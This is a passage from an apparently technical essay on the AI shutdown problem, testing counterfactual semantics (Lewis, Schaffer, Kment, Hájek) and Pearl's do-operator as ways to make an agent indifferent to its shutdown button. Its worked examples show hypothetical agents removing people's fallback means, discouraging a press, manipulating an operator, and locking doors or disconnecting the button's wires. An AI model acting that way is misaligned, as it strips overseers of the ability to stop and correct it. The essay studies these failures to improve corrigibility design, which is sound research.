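Conditioning on A, by contrast, discards every world where A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest. In the example of the family and the lights, it gave a probability of only about 0.21 that the family is home when the house is dark. The family is home with the lights on for 63 evenings out of 100. Imaging on darkness moves each of these to the closest dark evening, one with a blown fuse and the family still at home. The 3 evenings with the lights on and nobody home likewise move to dark evenings with nobody home. The family is still home on 70 evenings out of 100, so the probability that they are home stays at 0.70.

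Imaging also avoids the division by zero that worried Armstrong, because it only requires a closest world where the antecedent is true, however improbable that world is.

If several worlds tie for closest, imaging has to divide the probability among them. Lewis accepted this and called the result a "blurred" image. His truth condition doesn't determine how large each share should be, so calculating the probabilities requires an additional rule.

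Decision theorists have used the same idea for an agent's own acts. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, describes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's rule, which weights the value of each result by the probability of the counterfactual "if I did this, that would result". If there are no ties, this is the same as imaging on the act. *The Faulty Signal Problem* argues that deliberation needs imaging because conditioning treats an agent as a producer of evidence, while imaging follows the agent's beliefs about causes. The compensation term uses the same formula, but the agent supposes something about the button instead of its own act.

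### The coin case, step by step

Lewis never wrote about shutting down AI systems, so the two calculations here are worked applications of his ranking and not results from the literature. Suppose that the compensation brings the agent's expected total after each press to the value of $U_N$ in the closest world where the button stays unpressed. If the button does stay unpressed, the actual world is already the closest one, and the agent simply gets $U_N$. Its expected utility for an action $a$ is then

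$$E[U; a] = \sum_w P(w; a)\, U_N(\sigma(\text{not pressed}, w))$$

Watching the toss is still worth 5, since the button never goes down. Now suppose that the agent builds the arm. With probability 0.5 the coin lands heads, the arm stays still, and the agent gets 10. With probability 0.5 the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. To find the compensation for that press, we have to compare the worlds in which the button stays up:

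- The coin lands heads because of a small miracle in mid-air, so the arm never moves.
- The coin lands tails, and the arm jams because of a small miracle just before it reaches the button.
- The agent never built the arm, because of a small miracle some time before the toss.

Each of these has one small miracle and no large one, so the first and third items on Lewis's list don't separate them. The second item does. The world with the jammed arm matches actual history for longest, including the moment when the coin comes to rest on tails. It is therefore the closest, and in it $U_N$ is 0. The value of building the arm is

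$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

This is no more than the agent gets by watching, so any loss of utility from construction deters it. The one-in-a-million lottery device also gains the agent nothing, because a losing ticket still loses in the closest world where the device fails. The agent no longer has an incentive to remove an existing arm that presses on heads, either. The closest unpressed world after heads is one where that arm jams and the agent gets its 10, so leaving the arm alone and removing it are both worth 5.

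This result depends on the coin landing before the arm moves, which makes how it landed part of the past that the closest worlds share with ours. A coin tossed after the press would raise other difficulties.

### The failed-button case, step by step

With probability 0.6, people don't try to press the button. The agent finishes its work and gets 10.

With probability 0.4, they do press the button, and it works. There are again several ways it could have stayed unpressed. A few neurons might have fired differently, so that people decided to leave the agent alone. Or they might have made the same decision and pushed the button, but a contact inside it stuck. Both miracles are small, but the stuck contact comes later, so the world where it happens matches actual history exactly for longer and is the closest.

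From that point, events follow the ordinary laws. People see that the agent is still running, they fetch the bombs, and $U_N$ is 2. The world where they never decided to press has a future more like normal operation, but approximate similarity comes last on Lewis's list and can't make up for the lost match.

If the agent has given up 1 unit to remove the fallback, the closest world is again one where the button fails, but nobody goes for the bombs and the agent finishes its work with 9 units.

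| Action | People don't press (0.6) | People press (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the fallback in place | 10 | 2 | $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8$ |
| Give up 1 to remove it | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The agent therefore removes the fallback, even though the button works and nobody was going to use the bombs. It would accept any utility penalty below 3.2 to do so.

If we suppose that Nixon pressed his button, a fault that stops the signal makes a world more distant, because the fault is an extra miracle on top of the one that made him press. Oddly, if we suppose that the shutdown button stayed up, the closest world contains the fault, because it is the only miracle needed.

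These numbers are the same as for Armstrong's original proposal, in which a random event decides whether the signal gets through. The small miracle has the same role as his random event and leads to the same bad bets, because in the closest unpressed world the signal failed and the agent won its bet with the businessperson.

The failed-button case also shows that the agent isn't indifferent to whether people try to press the button, since it gets 10 if they don't and 2 if they do. Suppose it can't remove the fallback but can give up 1 unit of utility to cut the chance of an attempt from 0.4 to 0.1. Its expected utility is then $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 8.2$, compared with 6.8 if it doesn't interfere. This violates the second of the five requirements, that the agent have no incentive to prevent a press. The compensation does make the agent indifferent to whether the button works once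 people have pressed it.

Rewording the antecedent does not help much. Suppose the compensation depends on what would have happened if nobody had tried to press the button. In the closest world, a small miracle then stops someone's hand at the last moment, but that person still wants the agent switched off and will presumably try again a second later or look for another way. To arrive at 10, the antecedent has to remove some event from before people wanted a shutdown, and the designers would have to specify which one.

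### What a designer would have to specify

To use this account in full, a designer has to supply a similarity ordering of whole histories of the world around each history that might include a press. The agent works out its compensation before it knows which history is actual, so it needs to know the closest history without a press in every case. Even a toy world with ten yes-or-no facts at each of ten moments has $2^{100}$ histories, or about $10^{30}$.

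Nobody would write such an ordering out by hand. Lewis's ranked list is an attempt at a general rule, but it doesn't specify how to measure the size of a breach or of a region of match, and a programmer would also have to decide which regularities in the agent's model count as laws. The logic of counterfactuals doesn't settle these questions either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the formal constraints on similarity are minimal and that very many orderings satisfy them. Lewis didn't regard this as a defect, since ordinary counterfactuals are vague too and context usually makes them precise enough. But he conceded that a conditional based on comparative similarity "has no place in the language of the exact sciences", and a utility function that a machine maximises has to be at least as exact as that language.

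Unlike Lewis, a designer could choose an ordering of worlds because it produces good behaviour. *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity* (Williams 2007) distinguishes two aims for the ranking. It might capture similarity in the ordinary sense, or it might just be a technical device that we judge by its verdicts, and a designer needs only the second. But Lewis could test his ranking against many counterfactuals whose truth nobody disputes. For shutdown buttons there are only a few small test cases, and an ordering tailored to them might go wrong in the next one.

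Lewis also described a shortcut before offering his general account. We keep actual history until shortly before the time of the antecedent, make the smallest changes that let the antecedent come true, and then run the actual laws forward. He rejected this as a theory of all counterfactuals, partly because some suppositions, such as kangaroos without tails, concern no particular time, and partly because he didn't want to rule out backward causation by definition. Neither objection matters much for a button that people press at a known moment, and a programmer with a good simulator could carry out the procedure.

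Even so, the programmer has to decide how long "shortly before" is. Suppose the transition period lasts a second and the arm moves a tenth of a second after the coin lands. The coin then lands during the transition, when the worlds no longer have to match exactly. A nudge that turns the coin over may be as small a change as a jam in the arm. If the two resulting worlds are equally close and imaging divides the probability equally between them, the compensation after tails is the average of 10 and 0. Building the arm is then worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$, and the agent builds it.

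## Objections to similarity and proposed repairs

Lewis's ranking handles the coin case because the coin lands before the arm moves. It does worse when the coin lands later, and the best-known objection to similarity semantics involves such a coin.

### Morgenbesser's coin

In an example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, someone offers you a bet that a coin will land heads. You decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems plain that if you had taken the bet, you would have won. The toss is genuinely random, so the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world leave both results open.

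In one world you take the bet and the coin lands heads, and in another you take it and the coin lands tails. Both worlds need the same small miracle to make you accept, and neither needs a second, since tails was always possible. Both match actual history exactly until you answer, but not afterwards, because "yes" and "no" send different sound waves around the room. Only approximate similarity could then separate them, and Lewis gave it little or no weight. If it has none, the two worlds tie, and it is true only that you might have won, not that you would have. If it has a little, the verdict depends on irrelevant details of what happens next, and Schaffer points out that one can change the story to favour either world.

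The objection works only if your answer disturbs the coin's surroundings. Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, notes that if you are watching the toss on television thousands of miles away, the region around the coin can match the actual world exactly as long as the coin lands heads, and Lewis's ranking then gives the right verdict. One could also accept that you only might have won. Schaffer replies that if you had swatted the coin in mid-air, we would agree that it only might have landed heads. We judge the two suppositions differently, apparently because swatting a coin affects how it lands and betting on it doesn't.

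### A coin tossed after the press

The same problem can disrupt the compensation term, as a variation on the coin case shows. Suppose people may press the shutdown button, and a chance device then tosses a biased coin that lands heads one time in ten. $U_N$ is 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so the agent expects 1 if no one presses the button. If the compensation holds the coin fixed, the agent's total after a press is the same for each outcome, so it still expects 1 and gains nothing from a press.

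If the coin's result is allowed to vary, a world with heads and a world with tails tie for the closest unpressed world after a press. If imaging gives them equal shares of the probability, the total is 5 however the coin lands. The agent would then give up almost 4 units of utility to get its button pressed. The error disappears with a fair coin, but only because equal shares happen to match the odds.

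Letting approximate similarity break the tie could be worse. After people shut the agent down, it produces nothing. It also produces nothing in the unpressed world where the coin lands tails, so that world may resemble the shutdown world more than the unpressed world where the coin lands heads does. If this resemblance counts for more than how the coin landed, the compensated total is always 0, and the agent has a reason to prevent a press.

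### Schaffer's causal independence

Schaffer proposes counting a match between worlds only in regions that are causally independent of whether the antecedent holds. He adds this condition to both items on Lewis's list that concern matching facts and leaves the items about miracles unchanged. The coin's result doesn't depend on your bet, so a world where the coin still lands heads is closer. Your winnings do depend on the bet, so a match in them doesn't count. The result of the coin tossed after the press likewise doesn't depend on the button, so the compensation is 10 on heads and 0 on tails.

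The condition also answers an objection from Adam Elga, who showed that restoring the actual future after a change is easier than Lewis thought. Greta cracks an egg into a pan and fries it. If she hadn't cracked it, there would have been no fried egg. But there is a world where she doesn't crack an egg, slime "unrots" and warms into a fried egg, and everything afterwards goes exactly as it did in ours. That world needs only a tiny miracle, and it matches our future much as an ordinary eggless world matches our past. On Schaffer's version, the match with our future doesn't count, because that future depends on whether Greta cracks the egg.

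The repair makes closeness relative to the antecedent, so a designer would need a separate ordering for each event whose absence the agent might have to imagine. It also relies on causal independence, which is rarely perfect. Schaffer concedes that your answer will disturb the coin slightly through light and sound, and that people tend to reverse their verdict once they think about this. An agent with a detailed physical model would always take such effects into account, and in its model hardly anything after a press would be independent of the press. Someone would have to specify how much influence is too little to matter.

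Philosophers have worried more about circularity. Lewis wanted to explain causation through counterfactuals. Roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If counterfactuals in turn depend on causal independence, the explanation is circular. Dorothy Edgington and Stephen Barker both concluded that the counterfactual account of causation must be abandoned. Schaffer thinks it can be kept. The causal facts and the counterfactual facts could both depend on the arrangement of events in the world, and we would lose only a strict chain of definitions linking them. He doubts that concepts have strict definitions anyway.

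That seems a fair reply if the aim is to understand the two concepts. It is less useful to a programmer, who needs to know what to compute first. The causal facts would have to come from elsewhere, such as experiments or a model the designers supply.

The repair doesn't fix the failed-button case. People's decision to press doesn't depend on whether the button then works, so a match in that decision still counts fully toward similarity. The closest unpressed world is still the one where the contact sticks and people fetch the bombs.

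### Kment's shared explanations

Schaffer's examples mostly depend on approximate match or on a restored future. Kment found that a large region of exact match can also mislead, even when nothing strange happens to the future. He imagines a lottery inside a sealed box. A signal reaches device A, which passes it at random to device B or device C. The receiving device picks the winning ticket at random and sends its number to a display outside. In fact the signal goes to B, and ticket 17 wins.

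There is no reason to think ticket 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to C. But a world where C also happens to pick 17 matches ours exactly, everywhere outside the box, for the rest of time. Lewis's ranking therefore makes it the closest world where the signal goes to C, which implies that ticket 17 would still have won. By contrast, "If you had bought ticket 17, you would have won" seems true, and it requires the same number to come up.

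Kment's principle is that a fact shared by two worlds makes them closer only if it has the same explanation in both. When the signal goes to C, a different random process explains the win, so the shared win doesn't count towards closeness. When you buy the ticket, the explanation of the draw is unchanged, so the shared result does count. His new ranking puts sameness of laws first, then avoiding large breaches of law, then match in facts that have the same explanation, and last avoiding small breaches.

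This gives a more exact rule for coins tossed after a press. If the same device would have tossed the coin in the same way with the agent running, the actual result carries over. If the press changes which device tosses the coin, the compensation has to average over the results the other device might have produced.

Kment acknowledges that his principle gets some cases wrong. Suppose someone made a phone call ten years ago that helped set up a lottery, and her secretary had picked her phone at random from two identical ones. If she had used the other phone, today's draw would have had a slightly different causal history, but most people Kment asked still thought the same number would have come up. The principle needs a way to ignore such differences, and he had not found one.

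He also reports a case from John Pollock in which you leave your coat in a bar overnight. One potential thief passes it at 10 and another at midnight, each with some chance of taking it, and neither does. Lewis's and Kment's rankings both imply that if the coat had been stolen, it would have been stolen at midnight, because a later theft preserves more of actual history. That conclusion looks wrong. The same preference for late departures from actual history causes the problem in the failed-button case, so that problem is not specific to shutdown buttons.

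Treating early and late departures as equally close would not fix the problem. After a press, the compensated total would be the average of 10 and 2, which is 6, so leaving the fallback in place would be worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 6 = 8.4$. The agent would still do better by giving up 1 to remove the fallback, which would leave it with 9.

### Bets on the laws of nature

Small miracles have their own drawback, and the blog post *Decision-making under determinism* explains the underlying difficulty. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the distant past together settle what you will choose. We therefore can't hold both fixed when we ask what would happen if you chose differently, even though it seems that we should, since you control neither. Lewis held nearly all of the past fixed, which required a law to be broken.

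Ahmed, in *Causal Decision Theory*, published in 2013, turned this kind of difficulty against the theory of that name, which recommends the act with the best expected effects. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, adapts one of his problems. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them, and you must take one of two bets:

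| | Nothing breaks a law | Something breaks a law |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take A. But if you do, then on Lewis's account taking B would have required a miracle, so B would have paid $11, which is more than the $10 you get from A. If you take B instead, it pays $1, and A would have paid $0, again because of a miracle. B comes out ahead either way, so the theory recommends a bet that you are certain will pay $1 over one that you are certain would pay $10 if you took it. Keeping the laws fixed and letting the distant past differ does not avoid the problem, since one can offer the same bets on the initial state of the universe.

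Some philosophers answer that these are not genuine decisions, or that the situation is too outlandish for our judgements about it to carry weight. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2023) defend causal decision theory and blame the standard semantics, which implies that the laws would have been different if you had acted differently. They suggest either adding impossible worlds to the semantics or redescribing the decision with terms that refer to the same thing in every world. Adam Elga is more pessimistic. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, he argues that no theory that works by supposing each act in turn can give both the intuitive answer to a bet on the laws and the answer causal decision theorists want in a related problem, where the payoffs depend on a prediction of the choice.

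Kment responds by letting laws have exceptions, so that they can remain laws in a world where something breaks them. This protects bets about what the laws are, but not bets about whether anything ever breaks them.

The compensation term has the same fault. Suppose that $U_N$ includes 10 units if anything ever breaks a law of nature, and that the agent is sure nothing will. The agent expects nothing from this part of its utility if the button isn't pressed. But after a press, the closest unpressed world contains a small miracle, so the compensation includes the 10 units, and the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. An agent that values an exceptionless theory of physics would have the opposite incentive. Few agents will have such goals, but a designer who chose indifference to avoid having to understand $U_N$ can't rule them out.

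### Gallow's semantics

Gallow wants to say both that no law would have been broken and that the initial conditions would have been the same. He evaluates counterfactuals in causal models, which are sets of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes. In Morgenbesser's example, let $B$ be 1 if you take the bet and 0 if you don't, let $H$ be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let your winnings be $W = B \times H$. The coin landed heads, so $H = 1$. Changing $B$ from 0 to 1 doesn't change $H$, so $W = 1$ and you would have won.

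Anyone can write down a model that gives the answer they want, so Gallow also needs a test of which models are correct. His test uses similarity. An equation passes only if it holds in all the worlds not too different from ours at the relevant time in which the causes take other values. Among the worlds where you take the bet, the coin lands heads in some and tails in others, so how it lands is not a function of your betting. The test therefore shows that the bet alone doesn't influence the coin. It assumes no causal facts in advance, so it avoids the circularity that Schaffer accepted.

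The same test implies that your choice influences neither whether anything breaks a law nor what the initial conditions were. One correct model holds the laws fixed, another holds the past fixed, and causal decision theory then recommends bet A in both problems. But no correct model can contain all three variables, because a model has to allow every combination of their values, and if nothing breaks a law, the actual past allows only one choice.

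Gallow therefore gives up the standard principle that if two things would each have been true, whatever follows from them together would also have been true. On his account, the laws would have held and the past would have been the same, but we can't combine these into a single description of how the world would have been. His theory doesn't determine whether "either the past would have been different or something would have broken a law" is true, or how one should bet on that disjunction. He thinks it is unclear how one should bet in that case anyway.

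There may therefore be no closest world in which to evaluate $U_N$ for the compensation term. A designer would have to define $U_N$ on the variables of one correct model. This is a real restriction but probably a tolerable one, because any working system would require the designer to choose a limited set of variables.

### Hájek's case against "most similar"

In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Hájek thinks that repairs of this kind are a mistake, because the fault lies in considering only the worlds that come first in some ordering. Suppose a tritium atom did not decay last year, and we ask when it would have decayed if it had. A later decay preserves more of actual history, so on Lewis's ranking it would have decayed at the final moment of the year. But if we divide the year into seconds, the last second is the least likely, because the probability of decay is highest at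 the start and falls from then on.

The argument applies to any ordering of worlds, whether by similarity or something else. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false, but it comes out true whenever the ordering puts the Rome worlds first. Hájek also finds it odd that similarity should matter at all. He takes a typical counterfactual to be a prediction from a hypothetical starting point, and nobody thinks an ordinary prediction is true because it describes the future that most resembles some other course of events.

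Hájek would replace the similarity ordering with conditional chances. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if, shortly but not too shortly before the time of A, the chance of C given A was 1. This makes most everyday counterfactuals false. If you had released the cup, there would have been a tiny chance of an updraft catching it, so it is not strictly true that it would have fallen. Hájek accepts this and says that such statements are approximately true. His condition also makes it false that you would have won Morgenbesser's bet, since your chance of winning, given that you bet, was a half.

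Neither result is much of a problem for a compensation term, which requires an average rather than a truth value. In the biased-coin example, conditional chances give the correct total of 1 after a press.

It is hard to choose the time at which to evaluate the chances. In the original coin case, the time has to be after the coin lands, or the agent builds the arm just as it did on the conditional reading. In the failed-button case, it has to be before people decide to press. Once someone has started to press, an unpressed button probably means a stuck contact, and the bombs follow. Hájek lets context determine the time, within limits. A fixed rule such as "one minute before the press" could easily pick a time before the coin lands in the first case and after people have decided to press in the second.

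### Whether the repairs concede the point

Schaffer, Kment and Gallow all make the verdict depend on causal information or on explanation, and Kment takes causation to be the main example of explanation. Pearl's rival account starts from a causal model and needs no ordering of worlds. In Morgenbesser's example, the repairs seem to support his approach, because once we know that the bet doesn't influence the coin, we can keep the outcome of the toss fixed and work out the winnings without ranking worlds.

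There are two good reasons to resist this conclusion. Schaffer keeps Lewis's truth condition, which still applies when the antecedent breaks a law of nature. He notes that rival accounts based on causal independence tend to lose that generality. Gallow evaluates counterfactuals in causal models but uses similarity to determine which models are correct, so his theory depends on both.

These reasons matter more to a general theory of counterfactuals than to the design of a shutdown button. In the button's case, the antecedent is an ordinary event that breaks no laws, and the designers will probably get their causal model from engineering knowledge and experiments. To apply Schaffer's repair, they would first have to list what depends on the button and what doesn't. For a coin tossed after the press, that list already determines the compensation.

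## Pearl's structural models and the do-operator

A structural causal model represents what depends on what as a set of equations. Judea Pearl showed how to use these equations to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals without ranking possible worlds. Under his method, the agent in the coin case has no reason to build the arm. In the failed-button case, the agent still gives up some utility to remove people's fallback, because the do-operator disconnects the button from the people who press it.

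### The equations

*Human Control* uses the standard definition, in which a model has ordinary variables, exogenous variables, an equation for each ordinary variable and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Each equation gives a variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of an exogenous variable, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Once the exogenous variables have values, the equations determine the values of the ordinary variables.

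The failed-button case needs only one exogenous variable, $\varepsilon$, which is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Let $A$ be 1 if the agent removes the fallback and 0 if it leaves it in place. The agent chooses $A$, so $A$ has no equation. The other variables are whether people intend to stop the agent ($I$), whether the button goes down ($B$), whether people fetch the bombs ($F$) and the agent's normal utility:

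$$\begin{aligned} I &:= \varepsilon \\ B &:= I \\ F &:= I\,(1-B)(1-A) \\ U_N &:= (1-B)(10 - A - 8F) \end{aligned}$$

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes causal equations with the sign := because they run in one direction only. Changing people's intention changes the button, but moving the button by hand doesn't change their intention.

Since the button works, $B$ always equals $I$, and $F$ is always 0. The equation for $F$ still matters because it specifies what people would do if they tried to press the button and it stayed up.

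People's intention appears in the equations for both the button and the bombs. Sjölander includes all such shared causes explicitly, so that the exogenous variables can be independent. The paper's running example is a genetic lesion that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so smokers would have more cancer even if smoking were harmless.

### Intervening, and reasoning back from a press

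Pearl's notation $do(B=0)$ means that we replace the equation for $B$ by the constant 0 and leave every other equation alone. In the altered model, people still intend to stop the agent with probability 0.4, and they then fetch the bombs unless the agent has removed that option:

$$E[U_N \mid do(B=0); \text{leave}] = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8$$

$$E[U_N \mid do(B=0); \text{remove}] = 9$$

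Ordinary conditioning on $B=0$ gives 10 and 9 instead, since an unpressed button shows that nobody meant to press it.

These averages don't depend on whether anyone actually pressed the button. To work out what would have happened after a particular press, Pearl uses three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the agent left the fallback in place and people pressed the button.

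1. Update the exogenous variables on the evidence. The button went down, so people intended to stop the agent, and $\varepsilon$ is certainly 1.
2. Replace the equation of the antecedent. The button now stays up whatever people intend, so $B := 0$.
3. Compute the consequent from the updated variables and the altered equations. People try the button, it stays up, they fetch the bombs, and $U_N$ is 2.

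If the agent had removed the fallback, the same steps would give 9. We have to use the evidence before we alter the equation, because the evidence that the button went down would contradict the altered equation.

For an action $a$, the whole procedure fits into one line:

$$E[U_{N,\,B=0} \mid B=1; a] = \sum_\varepsilon P(\varepsilon \mid B=1; a)\; U_{N,\,B=0}(\varepsilon; a)$$

The subscript $B=0$ marks a value from the altered model. The probabilities come from the original model, where the press happened.

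### How much to pay after a press

With the fallback in place, the designers could set the compensation at 6.8, which they can calculate beforehand, or wait for a press and set it at 2, the result of the three steps. The coin case shows why the second amount is right.

Let $C$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let $A$ be 1 if the agent builds the arm. The model is $B := A(1-C)$ and $U_N := 10C$, with the coin as the exogenous variable. Intervening on the button $B$ doesn't affect the coin, so $E[U_N \mid do(B=0)]$ is 5 with or without the arm. The fixed compensation brings the agent's total to 5 after every press, which makes the arm worth 7.5. The compensation is calculated before the toss, so it doesn't account for the button being pressed only when the coin lands tails.

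Using the three steps, we infer from a press that the coin landed tails. The coin stays on tails when we set $B$ to 0, so the agent's total after the press is 0. The arm is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$, the same as watching, so any loss of utility from building it is enough to deter the agent.

This is easy to get wrong. A reader's comment on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a 2024 post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, quotes an old formula from Nate Soares in which the agent receives $U_S + E[U_N \mid do(\text{not pressed})]$ after a press and $U_N + E[U_S \mid do(\text{pressed})]$ without one. If shutting down always has the same value under $U_S$, the formula adds that value in both cases, leaving 5 for watching and 7.5 for building the arm.

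The two amounts are nevertheless closely related. If the agent receives the correct compensation after each press, its expected utility for an action $a$ is

$$P(B=0; a)\,E[U_N \mid B=0; a] + P(B=1; a)\,E[U_{N,\,B=0} \mid B=1; a] = E[U_N \mid do(B=0); a]$$

This holds because setting the button to "up" changes nothing when it stayed up anyway, a property Sjölander calls consistency. So the agent plans as though maximising the average fixed in advance, even though no individual payment should equal that average.

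The results in the two test cases follow directly:

| Case | Leave things alone | Interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 5 | 5, less the loss from building the arm |
| Failed button | 6.8 | 9 |

The agent therefore removes the fallback. It would also gain by making people less likely to want it stopped. *Human Control* reports that planning under an intervention on the instruction removes any incentive to influence that instruction, but this assumes that the causes of the instruction affect the agent's utility only through the instruction. In the failed-button model, people's intention also affects utility through the bombs, and the intervention blocks only the effect through the button.

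### Planning for both settings of the button

Since the agent ends up maximising $E[U_N \mid do(B=0)]$, designers could drop the compensation and give it that objective directly. *Human Control* analyses a version, called causal indifference, that adds a term for shutdown:

$$E[U_N \mid do(\text{no request})] + E[U_S \mid do(\text{request})]$$

This sum does not subtract $U_S$, so the agent has a reason to prepare for shutdown. In the building-site machinery example, including the stop command is worth $9.9 + 5 = 14.9$ and leaving it out is worth $10 - 1000 = -990$. The paper proves that such an agent obeys a shutdown request if obedience is possible and the penalty for staying on is large enough. The proof that shutdown also protects people must assume that the agent's best plans leave people able to tell when they need shutdown.

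The paper's own counterexample shows how that assumption can fail. An AI system can manipulate its operator, who may then fail to request a shutdown even when it is needed. The manipulation earns the system a small extra reward under its normal utility function. The system has no incentive to change the request or to avoid changing it, so it takes the reward. The operator's expected utility is $-1/4$, which is lower than under a shutdown.

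A commenter on *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proposes the same sum with adjustable weights and reports that it handles every counterexample they knew of. It doesn't handle the failed-button case. With a weight of 0.75 on normal operation, leaving the fallback in place contributes $0.75 \times 6.8 = 5.1$ and removing it $0.75 \times 9 = 6.75$.

### Olah and Taylor's rule

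In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Olah and Taylor replace these fixed weights with the real probability of a press. They compare two ways of acting, $d$ and $d'$, each of which may be random. The first determines how likely a press is, and the second determines everything else:

$$v_d(d') = \sum_b P(b \mid do(d))\; E[U \mid do(b),\, do(d')]$$

Here $b$ is the state of the button, and $U$ is $U_N$ if the button is up and $U_S$ if it is down. A way of acting $d$ is stable if no alternative $d'$ has a higher value of $v_d$ than $d$ does. The agent thus uses the true probability of a press but, when comparing ways of acting, ignores their effect on that probability.

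The intervention matters when the agent could tie the button to some other event, such as the asteroid strike. According to Arbital, setting the button by intervention is meant to remove the incentive to do this. The chance of a strike is 99% whether the button is up or down, whatever the agent has committed to. For the same reason, the arm in the coin case adds nothing, and watching is stable.

In the failed-button case, people press with probability 0.4 whether or not the agent interferes. The unpressed part of the sum is $0.6 \times 6.8 = 4.08$ if the agent leaves the fallback in place and $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$ if it removes it. Removing the fallback is therefore the stable action unless $U_S$ penalises the interference enough to outweigh this difference.

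The rule also gives odd results when the agent acts several times. Suppose it has ten turns, in each of which it can make a paperclip or shut down for good, and people press the button once it has made eight. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes if they never press the button, and the number of turns it spends shut down if they do. A reader of Olah and Taylor's post calculated that one stable policy is to shut down at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise to make paperclips until people press the button. The rule values each option at 50/9, or about 5.6. In fact, the agent gets nothing if it shuts down at once, since nobody then presses the button, and 2 if it waits for the press, so its true average is 10/9.

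Another comment there describes a more basic limitation. In its example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button then goes down if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button goes down, a staple is worth 2 if it stays up, and the other combinations are worth nothing. The sensible plan is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which is worth 2.5 on average. But the rule treats the coin as unrelated to the button, so that plan scores only 1.25 while always making paperclips scores 1.5, and the agent always makes paperclips.

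One reply argued that this is the intended behaviour, since the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore that channel. The commenter answered that we'd want a real system to treat signs that people want to shut it down as evidence that its goal is wrong, and to limit the damage while still not trying to influence them. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a related agent that ignores a hand moving towards the button and responds only once the button is down. It wouldn't make a serious effort to press its own button, but it also wouldn't avoid standing on it.

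### Taylor's die

In 2016 Taylor described a physical device that imitates the do-operator. A hidden three-sided die lands before anyone can press the button. With a very small probability $\delta$, it triggers a mechanism that holds the button up, and with the same probability it triggers one that pushes the button down. The rest of the time it does nothing. The agent sees the button but never the die, and its utility is

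$$U = q\,[\text{held up}]\,U_N + (1-q)\,[\text{pushed down}]\,U_S$$

Each bracket is 1 if its mechanism operates and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The expected value is $\delta$ times a weighted sum of $E[U_N \mid do(B=0)]$ and $E[U_S \mid do(B=1)]$. The factor $\delta$ doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the agent behaves as though someone had set the button by intervention, while using only ordinary probabilities. With $q$ close to 1, this is a form of utility indifference. If $q$ matches the real probability that the button stays up, it is close to Olah and Taylor's rule.

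The agent has no reason to press the button or guard it, because it values only worlds in which physical force on the button has no effect. It delays important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed and so knows which utility function to pursue. Taylor still concluded that the design fails, for two reasons.

One is that it makes bad bets. Suppose someone offers a bet that costs the agent 1 unit if the button matches people's intention and pays it 3 if it doesn't. In the worlds where the mechanism holds the button up, people intend to press it with probability 0.4, so the agent values the bet at

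$$0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$$

It accepts. In reality the button works, the die almost never interferes, and the agent loses 1 unit whether or not people press.

The other problem, which Taylor credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the failed-button case, where the mechanism holds the button up while people are trying to press it. One could instruct people never to use other means if the button fails, but Taylor considered that brittle and unrealistic. The instruction would also have people voluntarily give up their fallback, which is the outcome the agent prefers.

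### The missing link between intention and button

Both problems come from replacing the equation $B := I$. That equation makes the button a reliable sign of what people want. Without it, the button and the intention are independent:

| Intention and button | In reality | Given that $B=0$ | Under $do(B=0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't intend to press, button up | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Intend to press, button down | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
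| Intend to press, button up | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The last row never happens, but the agent gives it a weight of 0.4. The bet pays and people fetch the bombs only in that row. Arbital expresses a similar suspicion that, under Olah and Taylor's rule, the agent may misbehave because it attaches little or no probability to the actual world.

If cutting the link causes the trouble, one could intervene earlier in the causal chain. *Stop button* (2021) proposes intervening on people's wish to press the button. The agent's causal model is run twice, once with a variable $I$ for this wish held at "yes" and once with it held at "no" ($I = 0$). In the first run, the agent scores well if the button is pressed and the agent shuts down. In the second, its normal utility function determines its score. In the failed-button case, setting $I$ to 0 means that nobody tries the button and nobody fetches the bombs,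 so leaving the fallback in place is worth 10 and removing it is worth 9. The arm is no use either, because the coin doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

This gives the right answer in both cases, but it is harder to specify. A button is a physical object, but the designers would have to find the wish to press it inside the agent's model of people. They would also have to choose whose wishes count. If the second run requires that no human wants to press, normal operation needs the consent of everyone alive. According to the post, the agent also has no incentive to connect the button to machines it has already started, and it would monitor people closely for any sign of wanting to press.

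A critic in the comments objects that the agent might notice that people want to stop it because its plans alarm them, reason that this wish has ordinary causes and isn't an intervention, and lock the doors. The author replies that the agent learns its behaviour from simulated runs of both kinds and can't tell them apart, so a policy of locking the doors would score badly whenever people want to press the button. This reply seems reasonable for an agent that learns this way, but not for one that calculates the two values explicitly. The critic also points out that the agent could satisfy both halves of its objective by disconnecting the wires, pressing the button, and carrying on with its work.

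### Whether the do-operator is to blame for bad bets

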